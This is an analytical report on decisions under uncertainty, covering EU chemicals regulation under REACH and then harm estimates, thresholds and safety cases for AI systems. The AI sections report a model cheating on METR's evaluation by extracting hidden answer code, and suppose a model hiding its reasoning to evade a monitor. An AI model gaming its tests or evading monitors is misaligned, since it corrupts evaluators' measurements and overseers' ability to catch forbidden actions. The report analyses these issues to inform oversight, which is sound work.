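Information is worth most when the regulator could easily decide either way. At a probability of 0.9, the restriction still has a one in ten chance of being a mistake, but finding out whether it is one is worth only €0.8 million.

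Real tests make mistakes. If this one misses serious harm in one case out of five and raises a false alarm in one out of ten, the regulator will restrict the substance 24% of the time. In another 4% of cases the test misses serious harm, and in the remaining 72% the regulator rightly permits the substance. The expected cost is 0.24 × 10 + 0.04 × 40 + 0.72 × 2, or about €5.4 million, so the imperfect test is worth €4.2 million.

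The regulator has to subtract the cost of the test and the harm done while waiting from this €6 million. If the €40 million of harm would occur evenly over 20 years, each year of waiting adds €2 million of harm if the suspicions are right, or €0.4 million in expectation. A perfect test that takes three years and costs €1 million is still worth 6 − 1.2 − 1 = €3.8 million.

Suppose instead that four fifths of the damage occurs in the first three years, perhaps because companies are about to use up a large stock. By the time the test result arrives, a restriction could prevent only €8 million of harm and would still cost €10 million. The regulator would permit the substance whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing.

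RAC and SEAC apply a rough version of this reasoning to applications for authorisation. ECHA's *How to apply for authorisation* (2021) states that the amount of information applicants need depends on the size of the likely harm and how uncertain it is. Some applicants had estimated the harm at tens to hundreds of euros a year and the benefits at millions, and further study of the benefits would not have reversed that comparison. But the size of the harm alone does not show whether more data are worth collecting. The expected harm is largest in the last row of the table, where a test is worth almost as little as in the first.

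### How REACH obtains a missing test

If a company has left out a test that REACH requires, ECHA can demand it after a compliance check. Authorities use substance evaluation to request data beyond the standard list. A member state examines a substance that has raised concern and has twelve months to draft a request for further data. The companies and the other member states can comment, and the draft becomes a decision only if ECHA's Member State Committee agrees unanimously. Otherwise the Commission decides. Once the results arrive, the member state has another twelve months to finish its evaluation.

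If the test itself takes two years, these steps take more than four years in total, and a restriction takes at least another two. Waiting six years would use up €2.4 million of the €6 million that perfect information was worth in the invented case.

Umweltbundesamt (2021), the German environment agency, says authorities often have to wait for data on how substances affect the hormones of wildlife. Companies don't have to supply these data when they register a substance, so authorities get them only after laborious requests. The agency suggests adding them to the standard requirements. The environmental network EEB (2021) also complained that evaluation is too slow and burdensome for authorities and delays measures against the risk.

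A standard testing requirement would remove the delay for substances whose results turn out to affect the decision. It would also make companies spend money and use animals to test substances for which no result could change a decision. A reasonable compromise would be to require a cheap screening test for every substance and a long study only after a positive result.

Data also go out of date. As part of the abandoned revision of REACH, the Commission considered letting registrations expire after ten years. EEB (2025) called for three to five years, because many companies fail to update their files even when authorities identify new hazards.

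### Permission with conditions

Article 60(8) of REACH, which British law retains in *Granting of authorisations* (2021), makes every authorisation subject to a time-limited review and normally to conditions, including monitoring. A condition can reduce the risk directly, for example by requiring better ventilation. It can also produce data that were missing when the Commission decided. Umweltbundesamt points out that authorities otherwise have no procedure for collecting such information from companies using a substance, and must pay for their own surveys and measurements. An authorisation can require every user to report its protective measures and exposure levels, so that RAC has better evidence at the next review.

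ECHA's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* covers the opinions that RAC and SEAC had issued by December 2020. The committees recommended additional conditions or monitoring in half of these opinions, and the share rose from 41% in 2013–2016 to 56% in 2017–2020.

Data from authorisation applications have already changed one decision. In 2016 the Commission proposed a workplace limit of 25 micrograms of chromium(VI) per cubic metre of air. Applications then showed that almost all applicants had exposures well below 5 micrograms. The European Parliament asked for a stricter limit, and the EU settled on 10 micrograms until January 2025 and 5 after that.

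Conditions are a poor solution if nobody knows whether they work. ChemSec describes an opinion on decorative chrome plating, used on products such as shower heads and lipstick caps, in which RAC and SEAC estimated about 11 fatal cancers a year. The committees found that the protective measures in the application were not appropriate and effective, but still recommended that the use continue. The estimate may be too high, since several chromium applications assumed exposure of 2 micrograms per cubic metre when measurements in many plating shops were closer to 1. Even half as many deaths would be a lot for a decorative finish, and a monitoring requirement alone would not prevent any of them.

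Conditions also do not apply while an application is pending. According to ClientEarth, more than 90% of applicants apply early enough to keep using the substance while they wait, so the Commission's long delays postpone the protective measures as well as the decision.

### How long a permission should last

RAC and SEAC agreed in June 2013 to recommend a "normal", "short" or "long" review period for each authorisation, as ECHA's *RAC and SEAC agree jointly on the main principle* (2013) announced. They later set the normal period at seven years, the long one at twelve and the short one at, for example, four. To choose between them, they ask:

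- when a suitable alternative will be available, including the time needed for research, industrial trials and certification;
- how large the remaining risk is, and whether the company can reduce it further;
- what it would cost society if the company had to apply again sooner or stop.

The committees never recommend a longer period than the applicant has justified. Uncertainty also counts against the applicant, because weaker evidence makes a long period harder to justify.

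Applicants asked for review periods of 11.5 years on average, and the committees recommended 8.8. The committees shortened the period for 42% of uses, either because the company had not shown convincingly that alternatives would remain unavailable, or because its estimates of risks or benefits were too uncertain or used poor methods. They supported authorisation in almost every case, so they expressed doubt mainly through the length of the period. The clearest exception was coal tar pitch in clay targets for sport shooting, for which SEAC recommended no review period because suitable alternatives were readily available.

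The review period can vary widely between carcinogens. The applicant for MOCA, a hardener for polyurethane, asked for twelve years, but the committees recommended four. For technical MDA, a hardener for epoxy resins, the committees accepted the twelve years requested. By ECHA's figures, the benefits of using MOCA were only about four times the harm, compared with more than 10,000 times for MDA. New data could plausibly reverse that balance for MOCA but not for MDA, so an early review is worth much more for MOCA.

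A short period also has drawbacks. ECHA puts the average cost of an application at close to €200,000 per use, based on a survey that 40% of applicants answered. If a review report costs as much, a company with four-year periods pays about €400,000 more over twelve years than a company with a single long period. For MOCA, that is more than a year's net benefit. The company must also submit its report at least 18 months before the period ends. The shortest period the committees have recommended is 22 months, which would leave at most four months to collect new data. A short period is useful only if it leaves enough time to learn something. Since the chromium trioxide ruling, it cannot make up for evidence that the applicant should have supplied at the start.

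Companies also object to the uncertainty that temporary permissions create. AmCham EU's *A private sector view on REACH* argues that firms hesitate to make long-term investments in Europe if they do not know which substances they can use in three, five or ten years. Some of this uncertainty is intended, because a company that could count on permanent permission would have less reason to look for a substitute. *Action 3 Improving Authorisation and Restriction Processes* (2025), from the European chemical industry association Cefic, asks that companies be able to request a review of a derogation, for example when an alternative takes longer than expected. This is reasonable if authorities can also shorten a derogation when an alternative arrives early. Otherwise the reviews would mostly lead to extensions.

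### What the precautionary principle allows

EU law sets out when an authority may act without proof, but not which probability of harm is high enough to act on. As the Commission interpreted the precautionary principle in a communication of February 2000, an authority may rely on it if scientists have identified a potentially dangerous effect but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Any measure must be proportionate to the authority's chosen level of protection, must not discriminate, and must be consistent with earlier measures in similar cases. The authority must examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. It must also review the measure when new data appear, and it can make someone responsible for producing those data.

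The EU courts have taken a similar position. In 1998, in a case about British beef and mad cow disease, the Court of Justice held that the EU institutions may protect human health without waiting until the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the lower court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that this use made human infections harder to treat. But the court said that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. The authority needs a scientific assessment as thorough as circumstances allow, and the available data must adequately support the suspected risk.

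A regulator could lawfully restrict the invented substance at a probability of 0.2 if toxicologists had real evidence for their suspicion. The expected cost of restricting would be €0.4 million higher than that of permitting, but a regulator with a modest aversion to large losses would still restrict. The principle would not justify a restriction without evidence of a dangerous effect, however large the imagined harm.

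Neither the communication nor the rulings support reading the principle as a rule to ban whatever nobody has proved safe, though people sometimes describe it that way. Authorisation under REACH comes closer to such a rule, because applicants have to make their case, but it applies only to substances that authorities have already identified as of very high concern.

### False alarms and late lessons

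Critics of the precautionary principle argue that regulators who act on suspicion will restrict many harmless products and deprive people of their benefits. Its defenders answer that regulators have far more often acted too late. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 report by the European Environment Agency, is the best-known statement of the defenders' case. The agency asked specialists on various hazards to find the first warnings, establish how authorities had used or ignored them, and describe the resulting costs and benefits. In the classic example, asbestos, a British factory inspector reported harmful effects in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type until 1999.

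A false negative can lead to a great many deaths, as it did with asbestos. Such cases cannot establish how often early warnings are right, because a collection of hazards that turned out to be real contains few false alarms. Anyone who acted on every warning as weak as the first one about asbestos would also have restricted harmless products.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) proposed a definition of a regulatory false positive, or false alarm, and applied it to 88 cases that others had cited as examples of overregulation. Only four met the definition, including saccharin, a sweetener that American authorities had suspected of causing cancer. The EEA's second volume of late lessons (2013) repeated the finding.

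Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the question excellent but rejected Hansen and colleagues' answer. He objected that they had used a mix of questionable criteria and had counted many highly uncertain risks as real although nobody had shown any harm.

This objection could change the result a great deal. Four false alarms out of 88 is 5%. If, to take invented numbers, 40 of the other 84 risks are still unresolved and half of those prove harmless, the number of false alarms rises to 24, or 27%. Even a correct count would not give the error rate of precautionary regulation, because the 88 cases are a list of complaints, not a random sample of restrictions.

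False alarms are also harder to discover than missed hazards. Once an authority has banned a substance, companies have little reason to pay for studies that might clear it, and nobody keeps records of the products they would have made. Missed hazards can stay hidden too if they cause a disease that is already common. In its 2018 review of REACH, the European Commission acknowledged that the regulation's effects are hard to quantify because diseases appear late and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

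A fairer test would start with warnings and follow all of them, whatever happened to the product. A project listed in Grantome, a database of research grants, took this approach. It set out to re-examine more than 40 public warnings from 1947 to 1973 and look for features that distinguish the valid ones.

Late action has sometimes had extremely serious consequences, and several well-known examples of overregulation were not false alarms. But nobody has established what share of precautionary restrictions were mistakes, so a regulator cannot use the asbestos story or the figure of four in 88 to estimate how likely a new suspicion is to be right.

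### How to report uncertainty

A useful opinion gives ranges, states the direction in which each estimate is likely to be wrong, and identifies the assumptions that could reverse the decision. An official learns very little from two point estimates alone, such as an expected harm of €9.6 million and a restriction cost of €10 million. For the invented substance, the opinion might include this table, with amounts in millions of euros.

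| Assumption | Estimate | Plausible range | Likely direction of error | Value at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of serious harm | 0.2 | 0.05–0.4 | Unknown | Above 0.21 |
| Serious harm | 40 | 30–70 | Too low, because it omits pain and distress | Above 42 |
| Minor harm | 2 | 1–2.4 | Unknown | Above 2.5 |
| Cost of the restriction | 10 | 6–11 | Too high, because the figures come from industry | Below 9.6 |

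The uncertainty about minor harm does not matter on its own, because no value in its range changes the decision. Each of the other three uncertainties could reverse it, and correcting the two errors whose direction is known would strengthen the case for a restriction. A regulator who had only the totals would permit the substance, but with this table might well restrict it or first ask for better cost figures, which are probably quicker to obtain than a toxicity study.

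ECHA's template for restriction opinions, *Opinion on an Annex XV dossier proposing restrictions* (2016), provides space for some of this. It has separate sections for uncertainty about the risk and about proportionality, and a summary for each committee at the end. If there is too little information to evaluate a derogation, the members drafting the opinion must say so. RAC does not have to look for a lower DNEL if the one in the dossier already shows a risk. This saves time when the only question is whether the RCR exceeds 1, but SEAC's view of the avoided harm can depend heavily on whether the DNEL is slightly too high or a hundred times too high.

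False precision is easy to recognise in a ratio. In its review of authorisations, ECHA gives the ratio of benefits to harm for technical MDA as 17,326 to 1. The same table puts the benefits at €6.4 million a year and the harm at €0.0004 million (about €400). Because the harm is rounded to one digit, these figures are consistent with any ratio from about 14,000 to 18,000 to 1. ECHA presumably used more exact figures, but no model of exposure and cancer risk is accurate to five digits. A ratio of "more than 10,000 to 1" would have been just as informative for the Commission.

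The extra digits are harmless for MDA, because no likely error would reverse the conclusion. MOCA's ratio of 4 to 1 has fewer digits but needs much more explanation. It compares €0.4 million with €0.1 million, and rounding alone allows anything from about 2 to 9. ECHA used the lowest plausible benefits and the highest estimates of risk, which understates the ratio, but SEAC did not correct for effects that applicants had left out, such as competitors' gains, which overstates it. SEAC's estimates of the benefits for all carcinogens together were already a fifth of what the applicants had claimed. Another cut to a fifth would leave MOCA with more harm than benefit.

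## Estimating harm from AI evaluation results

Ranges and break-even values are at least as useful for AI systems as for chemicals, because AI tests provide only a small part of the information needed to estimate harm. Developers and government institutes test whether a system could help someone break into a company's network or make a biological weapon. Like an RCR, the results alone do not show how much harm to expect.

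### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces one in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data in 100 routine laboratory tasks. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than without it. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group the system and another group only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. A safeguard test measures how often refusals, filters and identity checks stop people who want to misuse the system.

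The table shows what AI tests contribute to a harm estimate. None of these tests is a risk assessment. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes an evaluation as a test of whether particular failures occur and how often.

| Part of the estimate | What AI tests contribute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Nothing | Records of past attempts, and a forecast of how many more people would try |
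| Chance of success without AI | Results of the group without AI in an uplift trial | The chance for a whole attack |
| Change in that chance with AI | Uplift trials directly, capability evaluations indirectly | A rule for converting scores into probabilities |
| Extent of use | Safeguard tests, in part | How many attackers would use the system or switch to another |
| Harm per success | Nothing | Damage from past attacks, or expert estimates |

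Even the partial contributions are easy to misread. Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests. If its errors are independent, someone who rephrases a request 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. The filter may stop nearly everyone who gives up after one refusal, but it will do little against a persistent attacker.

### The expected-harm formula

The basic formula is short:

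expected harm a year = attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success

In a hypothetical case, criminals attempt one type of attack 20 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed without AI, and each success causes USD 500 million of harm. The expected harm is 20 × 0.01 × USD 500 million, or USD 100 million a year. It rises by USD 50 million a year if AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.5, and by USD 200 million a year if AI triples it.

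| Case | Attempts | Average chance of success | Expected harm (USD million) | Added by AI (USD million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 1% | 100 | – |
| AI multiplies success by 1.5 | 20 | 1.5% | 150 | 50 |
| AI triples success | 20 | 3% | 300 | 200 |
| AI triples success, but only half the attackers use it | 20 | 2% | 200 | 100 |
| AI multiplies success by 1.5 and doubles the attempts | 40 | 1.5% | 300 | 200 |

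A system that triples attackers' success rate does as much harm as one that multiplies the rate by 1.5 and attracts twice as many attackers. An uplift trial would make the second system look much safer, because such trials do not measure how many people attempt an attack.

Incident records would correct a wrong estimate only slowly. Without AI, the chance of three years without a successful attack is 55%. If AI has tripled the success rate, the chance is still 16%, so three such years would not prove that the system is safe.

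### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

A capability evaluation is somewhat like a chemical hazard test, and access to the AI system is somewhat like exposure, since a dangerous ability does no harm if nobody can use it. Unlike a chemical, however, an AI system can change after the test, because developers retrain it and users connect it to new tools or give it more computing time. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with the skills can also remove its safeguards.

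An uplift figure can become too low or too high within months, even if the system doesn't change, because people adapt. Attackers learn to ask better questions, and if one system refuses they can try another. Defenders may use the same systems to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

Dose also has no agreed unit. An analyst could count hours of use, questions or the amount of text, but ten minutes of correct advice may help more than a month of wrong advice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that novices who exchanged more text with AI systems were not clearly more successful at growing cells. They interpret this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, but the evidence is weak. The estimated odds ratio of 1.39 had an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, and people who are stuck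 may ask more questions, which could hide a benefit.

### A price for AI-enabled cybercrime

The most detailed public attempt to apply the formula dates from July 2026. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, wanted a common measure for the differently worded danger thresholds in developers' safety frameworks. For cybercrime, they proceeded as follows:

1. They took an outside estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world USD 500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from USD 100 billion to USD 1 trillion.
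2. They divided this sum among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to attacks on whole countries, and assigned each a number of attempts, a success rate and a harm per success.
3. For each kind, they assumed how many extra attempts AI would bring and how many of these would succeed.
4. They added up the harm from the extra attempts and multiplied it by a number for how freely people can use the system.

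Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they start from 50,000 attempts a year and assume that AI adds 10%. If 60% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs USD 4 million, the added harm is

50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × USD 4 million = USD 12 billion a year

Over all ten kinds of attack, the total is USD 67.9 billion a year if the model is available to any paying customer.

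| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime without AI | USD 500 billion a year | Outside estimate from crime surveys and security spending |
| Success in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 6 of 10 trials | Test by the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Division among ten kinds of attack | USD 12–100 billion each | Assumption, fitted to the total |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 2–20% | Assumption |
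| Success of extra attempts outside attacks on large companies | 0.1–30% | Assumption |
| Effect of restricting access | 0 to 2 times the harm of public access | Assumption |

The six successes in ten trials are the only input that comes from testing the model, and they have little effect on the total. The estimated added harm would be USD 55.9 billion with two successes, the result for GPT-5.5, and USD 49.9 billion with none, because most of the estimate comes from assumptions about phishing, email fraud and other common crimes.

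The total also depends on which attackers benefit from AI. Anterola and colleagues count only the extra attempts, so they implicitly assume that existing criminals succeed no more often than before. If existing attackers on large companies also succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, the added harm from ransomware would be USD 32 billion instead of USD 12 billion. Including higher success rates for existing attackers in phishing, fraud, data theft and the other common attacks as well raises the total to about USD 164 billion.

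Other corrections would lower the harm estimate. Anterola and colleagues leave out the help that AI gives defenders. They calculate that if this help cancelled 75% of the added harm from the common crimes, the total would fall to USD 30.7 billion. They also have two estimates of how often a full attack on a large company succeeds. The simulated attack gives 60%, while multiplying expert estimates for each step gives 8.4%. They use the higher figure and do not resolve the difference.

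### The thresholds that follow

Anterola and colleagues judge whether the added harm is acceptable by comparing it with USD 1 billion, a figure from California's law on catastrophic AI risks. They use the figure only as a rough guide because the law refers to damage from a single incident, whereas their total consists mostly of small crimes spread over a year.

| Who can use the model | Harm relative to public access | Added harm (USD billion a year) |
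|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | 2 | 135.8 |
| Any customer | 1 | 67.9 |
| Any customer, with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | 39.3 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | 0.32 |
| The developer only | Close to 0 | Below 0.01 |

Safeguards would have to reduce the harm to about 1.5% (1 / 67.9) of its level under public access to bring it below USD 1 billion. The required level ranges from 0.7% to 7.4% across the interval for cybercrime costs. Nobody has shown that vetting customers achieves this. An auditor would need to know how often false identities pass the checks, how often users get round the refusals, and how easily criminals can take over a legitimate account.

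For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues propose requiring a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (small units of text) per trial. This threshold does not use the dollar figures. They defend it as a visible change in ability, because no model before 2026 had completed the attack.

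The rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, so that a decision doesn't depend on one lucky trial. But with the chosen method of calculating the interval, a single success always meets that condition. One success in ten trials gives a lower limit of 0.25%. The opposite error is also likely, since a model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten trials. With 50 trials, that chance falls to 8%, so the rule needs a minimum number of trials.

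Anterola and colleagues could not set a threshold for biological weapons because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that nobody can observe the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm. Their model multiplies the chances of success at six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. AI currently helps most with information. Help at a stage that people already complete 90% of the time can raise the overall chance of success by at most a ninth, while help with a difficult practical stage could raise it many times over. No standard test covers all the stages. Anterola and colleagues propose a future threshold of, for example, a doubled chance of success, provided that the increase comes from the practical stages.

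They take a different approach to AI systems that speed up AI research, and do not estimate harm. Their threshold is progress at five times the earlier rate for at least three months, measured with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview reached 2.7 times the earlier rate. This threshold is the easiest to apply, but it does not help a regulator compare the harm of faster research with what would be lost by slowing it.

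### A network of probabilities

Jackson, Raman and colleagues recommend a more flexible method, Bayesian networks, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026). These networks are diagrams of linked variables. Each variable has several possible states, and the analyst specifies how the probability of each state depends on the variables that influence it. When new evidence arrives, software updates the probabilities throughout the network.

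Their illustration concerns phishing, and its final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They cite an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of emails that an AI system had written and personalised, compared with 12% of ordinary phishing emails. Suppose that AI writes half of all phishing emails and that a filter stops 90% of both kinds. The chance that an email leads to a click is

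0.5 × 0.1 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.12 = 3.3%

If the filter stops only 80% of the AI-written emails, the chance rises to 6%. The network also gives the probability that AI wrote the email if somebody has clicked, which is 82% in the original case.

Benchmarks, attempts to break safeguards, and experiments with users can supply some of the probabilities. Police statistics and security companies' reports can supply others, although Jackson and colleagues warn that the companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. Experts have to estimate the rest. An analyst can weight each expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. If an expert puts a success rate at 50% with the weight of 20 observations, and a test then produces two successes in ten, the combined estimate is (10 + 2) / 30, or 40%. With a weight of two observations, it would be 25%, so the choice of weight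 can matter as much as the test.

The network in the paper is only an illustration, and Jackson and colleagues do not derive a numerical threshold from it. They acknowledge that no standard method yet exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities, and that society has to decide which risk is intolerable. The network approach is promising for phishing, where researchers can measure clicks and blocked emails. For rarer attacks, a network would organise the experts' guesses, but researchers would have few outcomes to test them against.

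### Novices in a biology laboratory

Uplift trials measure people's performance directly, but even a large one can leave a wide range of possible effects. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial on laboratory biology, recruiting 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI systems and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The AI developers' safety classifiers were off. Participants worked on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, and their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI.

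Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial cannot show whether AI made full completion more or less likely. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the low rate they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial found some signs of a benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

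In the invented case, a multiplier of 1.4 adds about USD 40 million of harm a year. At the upper end of the interval, AI would add USD 162 million, and at the lower end it would prevent USD 26 million.

Even this range is too narrow for a real attack, because it applies to a single task. If an attack requires three independent tasks and AI multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4, it multiplies the chance of completing all three by 1.4³, or about 2.7. The pooled estimate for the core tasks was only 1.3, which shows no such compounding, but the trial was very unlikely to detect it with nine completions in total.

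The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it used AI systems from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues say that it does not estimate the worst case. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, in which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the AI systems. They found that the systems had often given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. They also report that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. Uplift may have risen too, but measuring the increase would require a new trial with people.

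Other uplift figures are not comparable with these. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but those figures are based on scores for laboratory protocols, and a protocol with twice the score is not necessarily twice as likely to work.

### One model, three time horizons

Capability evaluations can be just as uncertain, as the research organisation METR (2026) found in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this length is the time people need for the task, not the time the model runs.

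GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how the evaluators scored cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, the standard method | 11.3 | 5–40 |
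| Leave those attempts out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 | Not reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, and there were few to begin with. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the general trend in AI progress that the model was not far ahead of others. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

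It is unclear whether a harm estimate should count cheating as failure. A model that finds and exploits a flaw in the test has shown a skill that a computer criminal could use, even though it has not solved the programming task. However, the flaw may have been much easier to exploit than a company's defences. Either way, nobody knows how to convert a time horizon of 11 or 270 hours into a chance of success for the expected-harm formula.

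### The charge of false precision

A total of USD 67.9 billion can mislead officials because it looks like a measurement, although most of its inputs are assumptions. They may remember the number without its caveats. A developer could also choose assumptions that bring its own system below the threshold.

Anterola and colleagues reply that the structure of the calculation matters more than the dollar figure because it shows which inputs are missing and which safeguards an auditor should test. They make a firm claim only about public access, where the added harm exceeds USD 1 billion whether cybercrime costs USD 100 billion or USD 1 trillion a year. Jackson and colleagues argue that using probability distributions instead of single numbers avoids false precision.

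Both replies are partly right. A vague phrase such as "significant uplift" depends on the same guesses but hides them. A distribution can also be falsely precise, if experts are too confident about its width. The firm claim about public access holds so easily partly because the reference level, USD 1 billion, is low. It is 0.2% of the assumed cost of cybercrime, so on these assumptions the harm from almost any widely used tool that helps fraudsters write emails would exceed it. The comparison a regulator most needs, between filtered access and access for vetted customers, depends on multipliers that nobody has measured.

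A break-even value is more useful than a precise total. Suppose a restriction would remove all the harm that AI adds in the invented case but cost USD 100 million a year in lost benefits. The restriction would be worthwhile if AI more than doubles the chance of success. The biology trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes values above and below 2, so a regulator relying on it would need either to have a larger trial run with current systems or to decide whether an unnecessary restriction would be worse than failing to impose a necessary one.

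## Using AI evaluation results to decide on deployment

An AI developer with a new system has much the same choices as a chemicals regulator. It can release the system, limit who may use it, or hold it back until the evidence or safeguards improve. In 2026 developers made several such decisions even though their test results left the likely harm uncertain. Companies, researchers and lawmakers have proposed rules for linking test results to these decisions.

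### Capability thresholds and risk limits

A capability threshold requires safeguards once a model can do something specific. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help towards making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI has committed to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it has also committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

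The main argument for capability thresholds is that a company can test for an ability before anyone is harmed and prepare safeguards in advance. But the test result shows only that the model needs safeguards, not how good they must be. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards state no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The level chosen greatly affects the expected loss. For damage of USD 200 billion, the expected loss would be USD 2 billion a year at an annual probability of 1%, and USD 20 million at 0.01%.

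A risk limit would supply that number by stating the highest probability the company accepts for harm of a given severity. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that a company that states no limit still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot examine it. An explicit limit also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. Stelling and colleagues would translate the limit into pairs of measurable conditions. For example, if a model can complete a certain attack, its filters must stop a certain share of attempts, and a risk model must show that this keeps the remaining risk below the limit.

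The risk model is the weak point because a developer just above a risk limit could get below it by changing an assumption, as with the cybercrime estimate by Anterola and colleagues. Capability thresholds are harder to manipulate in this way, so it makes sense to use them to trigger safeguards and to use a risk limit to decide how strong those safeguards must be.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has one, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. This format suits fast-changing technology because the developer can choose evidence that fits the system, and a reviewer can challenge each step of the argument.

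However, the developer writes the argument and has the same incentives as a company that writes its own socio-economic analysis. Arguments that depend on many claims are also weaker than they look. If a case depends on five independent claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is about 77%.

Safeguards that fail together cause a similar problem. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden action in 1% of risky situations and a monitor catches 90% of attempts, so an attempt goes uncaught in 0.1% of situations. If the model hides its reasoning when it misbehaves, the monitor may catch only 20% of attempts, which raises that rate to 0.8%. A reviewer should therefore ask for the safeguards to be tested together.

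### Comparison with systems already available

If criminals can already use an equally capable system, holding back a new one prevents little harm. Developers can therefore argue that only the added risk should count. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk does not rise. The EU's code of practice similarly waives the commitments on protecting a model from theft if anyone can download a more capable model.

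The weakness of this rule is that many small increases can add up. In the previous section's hypothetical case, criminals attempt an attack 20 times a year and each success causes USD 500 million of harm. A system that raises their chance of success by 0.2 percentage points adds USD 20 million of harm a year. Ten successive systems like this would each stay under a limit of USD 50 million on added harm, but together they would add USD 200 million a year. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

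A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 does not make the threshold harder to reach.

### Statistical certification and prior approval

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a procedure modelled on aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the conditions of use. The developer's system then undergoes a statistical test that requires no access to its internal workings and gives an upper bound on its true failure rate. The procedure's advantages are that it separates the political decision about acceptable risk from the technical measurement and gives a clear pass or fail.

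A tester who only counts failures needs about 3,000 failure-free uses to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and about 3 billion for a rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl's method needs far fewer. It makes small random changes to an input, records how close the system comes to a wrong answer each time, and fits a normal curve to the results. The tester then depends on the shape of the curve, as a toxicologist does when extending a dose-response line to low doses. On small networks, where an exact calculation was possible, the method was accurate to within 1%. But Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normal curve does not fit every kind of input, such as text with typing errors given to a language model.

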